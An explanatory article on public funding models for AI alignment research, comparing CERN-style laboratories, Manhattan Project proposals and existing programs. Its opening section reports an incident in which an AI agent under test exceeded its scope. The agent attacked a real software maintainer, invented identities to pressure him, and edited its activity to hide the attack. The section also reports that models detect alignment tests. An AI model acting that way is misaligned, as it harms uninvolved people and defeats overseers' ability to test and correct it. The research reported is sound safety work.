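# Government-funded programs for AI alignment research

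## What alignment research is and why governments are asked to fund it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it is done inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Since 2023, prominent AI scientists have urged governments to fund more of it, and some advocates want an effort on the scale of CERN or the Manhattan Project. A few governments have started funding it, with far less money than that. Britain does so chiefly through a fund called the Alignment Project, and the United States through a program called AI Forge.

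### A misaligned model

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several of them could break into computer networks. Each model worked as an agent, running commands and taking many steps on its own, and had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do.

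According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented several identities, and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

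Nobody had told Mythos 5 whether it could deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. The model had also described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The whole episode may therefore have been a misunderstanding.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a running summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet, and separately asked it questions about the same situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would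 harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do real harm, though this result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models.

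A missing skill cannot explain that gap, since the model could produce the right answer when asked. This is the difference between alignment and capability. A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as a significantly harder scientific problem, partly because models can often detect a test. In that earlier study, AISI looked for sabotage by three Anthropic models and found none, but the models could distinguish its alignment tests from ordinary use when prompted to. Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, and they suspect this was partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test.

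Most government AI institutes mainly test what models can do. AISI describes its role as evaluating and understanding the capabilities of frontier models, and its American counterpart at the standards agency NIST, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), works on testing and standards. Alignment research goes beyond measurement to study why models pursue goals their developers did not intend and how to prevent it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives two general causes. Developers train a model by rewarding it, but the reward usually fails to capture everything they want, so the model learns to pursue the reward's literal terms. Training data also cannot cover every situation, so the model may pursue undesirable goals in situations that are new to it. Remedies under study include better ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot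 easily check, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain and predict its behaviour. Researchers in a neighbouring field, AI control, accept that training may not remove misalignment and look for ways to keep a system within safe bounds even if it is misaligned.

### Who does the research, and with what

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold of size or computing power, so last year's frontier model may not be one today. Companies that train such models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier companies.

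Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. Outsiders usually have only black-box access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect or change the internals, and much interpretability work requires it. Some developers publish their weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Research also takes compute, the processing power needed to train, run or study models.

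The Singapore document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They are a fair cross-section of the people involved in alignment research, though the document covers AI safety as a whole. They include staff of the three companies just named, academics from universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua, researchers at non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research, and officials from the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. Non-profit work has had modest funding. By the count in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The sectors also overlap, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a government-led fund.

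### The arguments for public money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and people can't easily be kept from using it. A published method for training more honest models fits the description well. The company that develops it pays the whole cost and its competitors get it free, so companies can be expected to do too little of this research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to the frontier companies. Exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and its results spill over to rivals. This is the standard case for public research grants, and Trout calls such grants "essential".

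Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, also sets out where the argument is weak. Much safety work improves the product, so companies have a commercial reason to do it without government help. For example, customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a company that fixed the problem would win business. The shortfall should appear in work on rare catastrophes, which brings no reliable advantage over rivals. As evidence, Trout cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Neither is strong evidence, and the survey records what experts would like but doesn't directly measure what companies spend.

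Market incentives may produce too little investment in safety even for everyday faults, such as toxic output and unqualified advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Making the language model safer lowers accident costs for all of those firms, but the developer benefits only through the fees it negotiates with each. Because part of the gain goes to others, the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the market. The firms that buy access, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise their industry's profit. Tsoy did not consider catastrophes.

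A related complaint is that company research drifts toward whatever sells. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes the critic Dai as saying that alignment work under financial incentives "often turns into product development in disguise". If so, a public funder needs to work out which projects companies would not have paid for themselves. The public-good argument depends almost entirely on additionality, the share of funded research that would not have happened without the funding.

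Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a 2024 statement in which a group of scientists meeting in Venice called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the label fits, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. If it does, everyone else benefits when one government pays for alignment research, so each government has some of the same reason to hold back that a company has. This is one reason to want states to pool their money.

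Another concern is that companies have a conflict of interest when they study their own models, because the faults they find can drive away customers or bring in regulators. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that these incentives may keep companies from studying such faults thoroughly or publicising what they find.

The Mythos 5 case supports the conflict-of-interest argument in some ways and weakens it in others. AISI, a public institute, caught the behaviour and disclosed it on August 4, 2026. Anthropic's own assessment followed in October, so it is unclear from this case what the company would have disclosed on its own. But Anthropic had already published an analysis of an earlier incident of its own, in which it acknowledged that its monitoring would probably have missed this kind of behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.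 A company trying to hide bad news would be unlikely to publish that. Public bodies also have reputations to protect. AISI was investigating an incident that its own test settings had made possible, and it is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for review. On balance, the conflict-of-interest argument is a good reason to fund independent testing but a weaker reason to fund new alignment methods, because companies have good reason to want those methods to succeed, although they may still prefer some research questions to others.

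A company may not bear the full cost of a disaster it causes, because its losses stop at bankruptcy and victims and the state carry the rest. Trout considered a sudden liability of $20 billion and concluded, using 2025 figures, that the largest technology companies could pay it while many AI startups plausibly could not. A government might also rescue a company it considers vital to the economy or national security, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) discusses a less extreme case, in which one firm's AI agents harm other firms and the investors behind those agents do not bear the full cost.

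Trout was surprised to find that bankruptcy is a smaller part of the problem than earlier writers, Trout included, had supposed. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident, and puts more weight on the race for market share. Revenues from frontier models have also grown by more than 400 percent in a year, according to the Singapore Consensus, so the sum that would bankrupt a developer has probably risen. More important, the bankruptcy argument shows only that a state has an interest in someone doing the research. Stricter liability, or the compulsory insurance that Trout favours, would shift the cost back to the companies without the state having to fund any projects.

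### A third of the budget

The best-known spending target in the debate comes from a paper by Bengio and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. By the estimates they cited, 1 to 3 percent of AI publications at the time were about safety. The third was meant to cover much more than alignment, including tests for dangerous capabilities, work on bias, and defences against misuse. They also asked governments for grants, prizes, and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone manages to develop it).

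OpenAI had already promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI more capable than people. It later disbanded the team working on the problem. By 2026, new proposals were setting shares of compute instead of shares of budgets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research.

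Gan asks where the extra compute should come from. Gan's model starts with a company that gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The 5 percent is an assumption, not a measurement. In a scenario where this split carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to safety, with the heaviest use early, lowers the probability to 51 percent. Both probabilities depend on the scenario's built-in risk judgments. The reasoning about timing applies more widely. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later step, so the same compute provides more protection when used at the start. However, any fixed share would be hard to enforce, because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and legitimate safety research can make models more capable.

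Public funders have taken small steps in the direction Bengio and colleagues wanted. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and now has over £27 million. By comparison, the Singapore Consensus forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy.

### Forms of organisation

Even people who agree that the state should act disagree about who should do the research. The proposals and programs take four main forms:

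- a central laboratory, meaning a single publicly funded institution that employs researchers and owns its own equipment, such as the proposed "CERN for AI";
- a government institute with its own researchers, such as AISI;
- a grant program, which gives public money to outside researchers for projects chosen by competition, such as the Alignment Project;
- private research that the state supports or requires, such as the research that insurers would fund under Trout's insurance mandate.

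One organisation can combine several of these. AISI employs its own researchers and also leads the Alignment Project.

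## The case for an international laboratory modelled on CERN

Most plans for a central laboratory start from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it by a treaty that took effect in 1954, and Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs (€1.4 billion) a year. CERN employs around 2,700 people, and some 12,000 outside scientists from universities and institutes worldwide use its machines.

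A large particle accelerator costs more than most countries will spend on physics, and thousands of researchers can use the same one. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while groups of universities design the detectors and cover much of the cost from their own grants. The founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and obliges CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

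The CERN model has an obvious appeal for people who want public alignment research. A treaty would partly protect the laboratory from the next election or budget cut. University researchers who can't pay for compute could share the laboratory's, as physicists share a collider. Published results would reach every developer, including those in countries that paid nothing.

"CERN for AI" has become a label for proposed institutions with little in common. Some would only study models that companies have built. Others would build frontier models themselves, and the most radical would be the only place in the world allowed to do so.

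### Safety research only

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues compared four kinds of institution in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). An expert commission would establish what scientists agree on about AI's risks and benefits, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. A governance organisation would set safety standards and help states meet them, perhaps with monitoring. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop advanced systems and spread them to countries that might otherwise go without. The fourth, the AI Safety Project, most resembles CERN. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them a lot of compute, and companies would provide advanced models for them to study. Ho and colleagues worried that companies might refuse to share their models and that the project might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

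This version requires the least of governments. No company has to close or merge, no country has to accept a ban, and the laboratory does not join the race for more capable models. It also fits the public-good argument best, since the laboratory could give its methods away without losing anything.

Open publication would still have limits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe how safety research could backfire. If researchers found a way to get the same performance from a smaller, less opaque model, anyone who applied the technique to the largest existing models could make them much more capable. A safety laboratory would therefore need a way to decide what to withhold. It would also have no power to make companies use its findings, which would matter mainly when a method is expensive or makes a product slower or worse.

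### A European laboratory with its own models

A laboratory that trains its own models can study their internals without a company's permission. The most detailed plan for one is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" that would do everything from basic research to finished applications, including some work on chips. The institution would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, of which about €25 billion would go on data centres. Its average annual cost would be seven or eight times what CERN spends in a year. The estimate comes from the think tank's first report on the subject, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024).

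The internal design draws more on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, than on CERN. Program directors would have wide freedom to hire, award grants and choose partners. Each would spend three months defending a plan before outside experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out. Networks of universities and companies across Europe would carry out ordinary programs, while in-house teams at a secure site would handle sensitive programs and train large models. The planners would be content if only about a tenth of the programs reached their goals.

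A Member Representative Board of politicians from the member countries would control the institution. Two panels of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other on when to scale up or release a model. Companies could advise but not vote. The Centre for Future Generations preferred politicians to scientists on the main board because it expected governments to seek influence anyway and thought they should do so openly. However, it wanted to keep the politicians away from individual programs, since each country might favour projects that helped its own industry.

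The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and have access only to lower-security research. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to approved firms. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell access to the running models instead.

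The plan does without a treaty, which is what gives CERN its independence. The planners think a treaty would take too long, and a legal analysis they commissioned recommended a Joint Undertaking instead, which the EU can set up under its existing treaties. This is an EU body that can combine money from the Commission, national governments and companies, and can set its own salaries. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. But by the end of 2023 it had only 36 staff and had missed its recruitment target. EuroHPC attributed this to its small administrative team and the scarcity of specialists, while the Centre traces EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance.

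The most important clause for alignment is a promise to spend at least a quarter of both compute and staff costs on foundational research, which includes interpretability, systems with mathematically guaranteed limits, and more reliable reasoning. A quarter of €30 billion is €7.5 billion, more than two hundred times the budget of Britain's Alignment Project. Even if half of that went to work companies would have done anyway, such as making chatbots invent fewer facts, the rest would far exceed the budget of any existing public alignment program.

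The other three quarters of the money are harder to defend on safety grounds. Much of the case for the laboratory is economic, and the planners want it to help European industry from its first day. They expect this commercial pressure to shift money toward quick results, so they want the 25 percent floor. If the laboratory succeeded, it would also be another frontier AI developer, and American and Chinese companies would have no new reason to slow down.

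### Pooled development

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, tries to deal with that competition directly in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to merge their efforts gradually into one civilian project, which might have several sites. The order of the steps is central to the plan. Members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to keep even the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. They would then work together on safety and agree on the tests a model must pass before they scaled it up. They would wait until after that to combine their compute and trade secrets to build systems well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, partly through weaker versions of the models.

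During the safety step, rival companies would attack each other's models to find faults, which they rarely do now. AI systems would do a large share of the safety research under human supervision. Outside scientists would study the most advanced models on site or through specially designed connections, so they could do interpretability research on these models without working for a frontier company or needing the weights to be published. Brundage also wants a public debate about how much risk to accept, for example whether the next level of capability justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

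A merged project could put the best security engineer and the best safety researcher on the same system. They may now work for different companies, and neither may work for the one with the most dangerous model. If the project had a long lead, it could also stop to fix problems with less risk of being overtaken, whereas a company with rivals close behind loses ground whenever it pauses.

The lead might not give a merged project much time. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a year at most, so the project would have to get well ahead of other developers before it could delay for long without losing its lead. Brundage expects the members' combined compute and ideas to achieve this, but they would not combine them until the third step. Until then, the companies would keep competing while cooperating on safety.

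Brundage's coalition extends beyond democracies. Brundage concedes that distrust between the United States and China is a serious obstacle, but argues that a global project can't simply ignore either country. The plan leaves military uses and the division of profits largely undecided. To guard against concentrated power, it would keep the technology in one place but spread control over it, requiring wider consent for the biggest decisions and perhaps letting randomly chosen citizens make some decisions.

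The philosopher William MacAskill would begin with a smaller group. His draft treaty, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, would create a joint organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up under interim agreements in 1964. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

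Members would receive votes according to their investment. The United States would hold 52 percent and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The project would hire one or more companies to do the building. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the organisation's approval. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would receive part of the profits, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

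The main aims of Forethought's plan are to stop any single country from controlling AI far more capable than people, and to give the developers a monopoly so that they could slow down at the most dangerous moments, if only for a few months at a time. To enforce shared control, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have a switch that could shut down the data centres. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept those switches. Without them the arrangement looks weak, because half the compute would be on American soil and the company running it would probably be American.

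Washington might agree to a shared laboratory because it would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and because its partners could threaten to withhold the Dutch lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. MacAskill thinks such threats would be credible only if leaders expected AGI soon. MacAskill has also become less sure that the project is worth having, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

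### A single permitted developer

MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, goes further than either plan. Hausenloy and colleagues would make it the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Countries that signed its treaty would ban every other training run above 10²⁴ operations and order cloud-computing companies to block them. They would also track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. Specialised systems, such as those for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue as before.

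MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to build provably safe versions of them. It would move to slightly more capable models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff would undergo strict background checks and work on computers cut off from the internet, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. All signatories would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on.

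The case for such a drastic measure is that nobody could gain by cutting corners, whereas every other plan leaves some rival free to go faster, at least at first. MAGIC would also take effect before a dangerous model exists. Inspecting a finished model may be too late if it acquired dangerous abilities or was stolen during training.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would ever agree to their proposal, which also makes demanding technical assumptions. Nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe, so waiting for proof could halt development indefinitely. Supporters might welcome that, but it would leave few benefits to share. GPT-4, the leading model when they wrote, had probably used about twenty times the permitted compute, and the limit would have to keep falling to cover smaller and smaller machines as researchers learn to do more with less. Hausenloy and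 colleagues also admit that one secretive institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Cost | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Safety research on models that others have built | Not fixed | No estimate | Continue, and supply models |
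| European laboratory (Centre for Future Generations) | Research, frontier models and applications, with a quarter of spending on foundations | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Continue; can fund programs, license models and advise |
| Pooled civilian project (Brundage) | Security and safety first, then AI beyond human level | A growing coalition of countries and companies | No estimate | Merge their efforts by stages |
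| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | AGI under joint control | Nine founding democracies; others may join | No estimate; members buy shares | Build AGI under contract; need approval above 10²⁷ operations |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Sole development of advanced AI | All countries that sign the treaty | No estimate | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |

### How far the comparison holds

Particle physicists competed with other public laboratories, which published their results. No company was racing to build a larger collider and sell the results. A shared AI laboratory would compete with companies that already own more equipment than it could buy. In 2025 the EU capped its investment in the computers for a single "AI factory", a publicly funded computing centre, at €400 million. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that this would pay for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while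 OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

This is a much bigger problem for a laboratory that wants to train the best models than for one that wants to study them. A physicist can't do the experiment without an accelerator, but an alignment researcher can do a lot with an older model whose weights are public, and needs frontier models mainly to check whether the results still hold for them. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, so researchers in twenty cities could in principle work on the same one. The economic case for gathering everyone around a single machine is therefore weaker than it was in physics. A safety laboratory would have to share compute and permission to examine frontier models.

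Particle physics and AI differ more sharply in their need for secrecy. CERN could promise to publish everything because discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no military use. A frontier model can help its owner break into computer networks, and anyone who copies its weights has the complete model. Each plan to build frontier models therefore gives up some of CERN's openness. The European laboratory would have a secure inner zone, and MAGIC would be about as secretive as a weapons laboratory. Brundage would put security first and might even keep some members from learning each other's technical secrets.

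Countries that distrusted each other could join CERN at little risk, because there was almost nothing to steal. An AI laboratory that guards its model weights has to decide which countries to trust, and every country it turns away has a reason to start its own project. Even CERN, which had no military secrets to protect, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

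AI hardware also ages faster than a particle accelerator. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it began running in 2008, and with upgrades it should operate until about 2041. AI chips last about four years on average. The Centre for Future Generations estimates in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that covered the full cost of a leading model when governments agreed to it would cover a little over 2 percent of the cost three years later. An international laboratory would need a budget that could grow very quickly, and parliaments seldom grant such a budget to a body they don't control.

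Several advocates have noticed that CERN is a poor fit for AI. Brundage is unsure whether to keep using CERN's name, and MacAskill chose a satellite company with weighted votes and profits for its investors as his model instead. The idea of pooling money and equipment under a governing council still applies, and a safety-only project could copy it fairly closely. A laboratory that builds frontier models would have to be faster, more secretive and much more expensive than CERN.

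### An inspection agency instead

Some critics think the idea distracts governments from regulating AI, which they consider more urgent. They want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research won't supply either. If disaster is possible within a few years, they argue, governments should agree on limits now and then create an agency to verify them.

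The critics base this on which version of CERN for AI they think could happen. Governments might well pay for a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, since it promises jobs and independence, but the critics think it would do little for safety. They think merging the companies and pausing everyone else's work would do far more, but they see no chance that the companies would agree.

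The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed that governments build both an inspection agency and a CERN for AI. The agency would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices. The CERN for AI would train frontier models in one facility and share them under the agency's supervision, giving countries something in return for accepting inspections. Nuclear diplomacy used a similar bargain, offering countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. In a 2023 essay on superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders also called for something like the IAEA and suggested that governments might set up a project for existing efforts to join.

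An agency that had to judge whether AI models were safe would also need the research that a safety laboratory exists to produce. It could enforce a limit like MAGIC's with methods that mostly exist, by counting chips and perhaps verifying how much compute went into a training run, much as nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium. But it couldn't certify that a model was aligned, because models can often tell when someone is testing them, as AISI found. Brundage adds that outsiders still lack a way to verify a system's safety without putting its secrets at risk.

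The critics' argument is strong against a European laboratory that would add a competitor without restraining anyone. It is weaker against the AI Safety Project, which would cost far less, wouldn't require rival powers to agree on anything, and could supply tests for an inspection agency to use. But diplomats have limited time, and if they can negotiate only one AI treaty in the next few years, it should be a treaty on limits.

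### What governments have done

No group of governments has yet opened a shared laboratory for alignment research. The EU has come closest to a commitment. In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.

The promise became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on the EU's portal for researchers, calls it a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI.'" The pilot started in November 2025 with €107 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). A further €600 million from the EU's research budget will pay for computing time reserved for scientists. RAISE has no central site. It mainly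 aims to help scientists use AI, for example to improve cancer treatment or predict the effects of earthquakes, though the Commission also wants it to advance frontier AI.

Basic research on AI itself has a smaller place in the plan. *Apply AI*, a call for proposals in CORDIS, the EU's research database, asks leading institutes to form a distributed "European AI Institute" with a shared research program and jointly supervised doctoral students. The call mentions technological sovereignty and pushing the frontier, but not safety or alignment. The think tank behind the €30–35 billion blueprint had wanted RAISE to have a central hub for foundational research. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warned that RAISE could end up as "everything and nothing at once" without more focus.

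In October 2026 the Commission began collecting pledges of models, computing time and training from companies and foundations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral among the first to sign up. CERN takes part as a user of AI and is working with Mistral on what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics.

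Much more money is going into computing centres. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the competition to build them opened in July, and in November Xinhua reported that von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion. This is close to the price of the whole European laboratory in the 2025 blueprint, most of which was also for data centres. Europe may therefore get the machines that the blueprint called for without the institution that was meant to direct their use. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) also announced support for a group led by the Italian firm Domyn, which will build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages.

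The closest project to a central laboratory comes from a smaller group of countries. France, Germany and the Commission planned a non-profit frontier laboratory for early 2026, with competitive salaries and the freedom to pursue research that companies find too risky. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan and urged the founders to center the laboratory's mission on interpretability, robustness and human control. On December 2, 2026, seven countries and the Commission launched what appears to be the result, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), lists the founding countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

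EFAI is a non-profit whose private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of what the 2025 blueprint asked for over three years. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, so even with free computing time, EFAI may struggle to keep up. The initial funding would make EFAI one of the world's largest funders of alignment research if it chose that subject, but its founders have so far presented it as a way to depend less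 on American and Chinese suppliers.

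## The case for a national program modelled on the Manhattan Project

A single government can start a research program without waiting for a treaty. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that some people would use a similar project to advance AI and others to keep it within safe limits. The idea first drew wide attention in 2023 as a plan for safety research, but American officials now mostly use the phrase "Manhattan Project" to mean a race to develop AI.

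### Hammond's proposal

In a May 2023 Politico article, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). His main worry was the speed of AI progress. Within two years, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for a weak form of AGI from around 2040 to 2026. Hammond doubted that ordinary rule-making could keep up.

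The government would begin by compelling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture. Officials from the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as NIST would oversee it. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules, which would sort research into three tiers:

- Green covers work that uses or extends existing models, including nearly all commercial products. Companies could carry on as before.
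- Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. Companies would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private.
- Red covers the largest training runs. Companies could carry these out only in secure data centres owned by the government.

The red-tier data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so a model couldn't escape onto the internet. Companies would test their most dangerous models there, and the government would require the companies to work together on alignment. Other public data centres would let academics study the internals of large models. The government would also train models for its own use, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

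Hammond wanted public money for research that companies had little reason to do. This included deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study how they fail, which he considered too risky for a private company. It also included interpretability. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, but only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour. A model designed to be easier to understand might perform worse, and companies weren't eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

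The plan would also create more dangerous AI. Hammond wanted the government to train models far beyond what companies could afford, so that researchers would learn what such models can do years before they reached the market. He accepted that this might produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, but preferred to find out in a sealed facility. If the pessimists are right about alignment, he argued, either everyone is doomed anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting it down. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a pessimist who thinks that ten more years of research might help has good reason not to build the dangerous model sooner. Isolating a model from outside networks also would not stop it from manipulating the people who work with it.

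The proposed budget is also out of date. Hammond estimated that GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million to train and thought that several billion dollars would take the government well past the frontier. If training costs have since risen 3.5-fold a year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, the equivalent model in 2026 costs about $8.6 billion. A government that spent several billion dollars on a training run might now be behind the companies.

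### The San Francisco Project

Later the same month, Salon published a sociologist's call for a "San Francisco Project", an international effort "even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project" that would bring leading researchers together to work out how to build safe AI. The sociologist found the case for pausing AI development compelling, but thought a pause was politically impossible when companies stood to make so much money. Funding a great deal of safety research seemed more realistic to the sociologist.

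The project could take any of three forms. Governments could put researchers and computers in one facility cut off from the internet, or give large grants to groups of universities. They could also offer prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. Whatever its form, the project would have to work only on safety, or it would further speed up progress in AI capabilities.

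That condition separates the San Francisco Project from Hammond's, and it is harder to meet than it sounds. Safety research overlaps with capability research, and any government that felt it was falling behind would be tempted to use a facility full of the world's best AI researchers and computers to build a bigger model. Grants to universities carry less of this risk because no single official could redirect them all to that purpose.

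### What a program on that scale would cost

The Manhattan Project was expensive, though it cost less than many people assume. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares it with the Moon landings and the energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Stine wrote the report for the Congressional Research Service at a time when some politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy.

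The last column of the table shows what each program's peak share of GDP would amount to today, assuming US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

| Program | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Average per year, 2008 dollars | Share of GDP in peak year | Same share of GDP today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% | About $130 billion |
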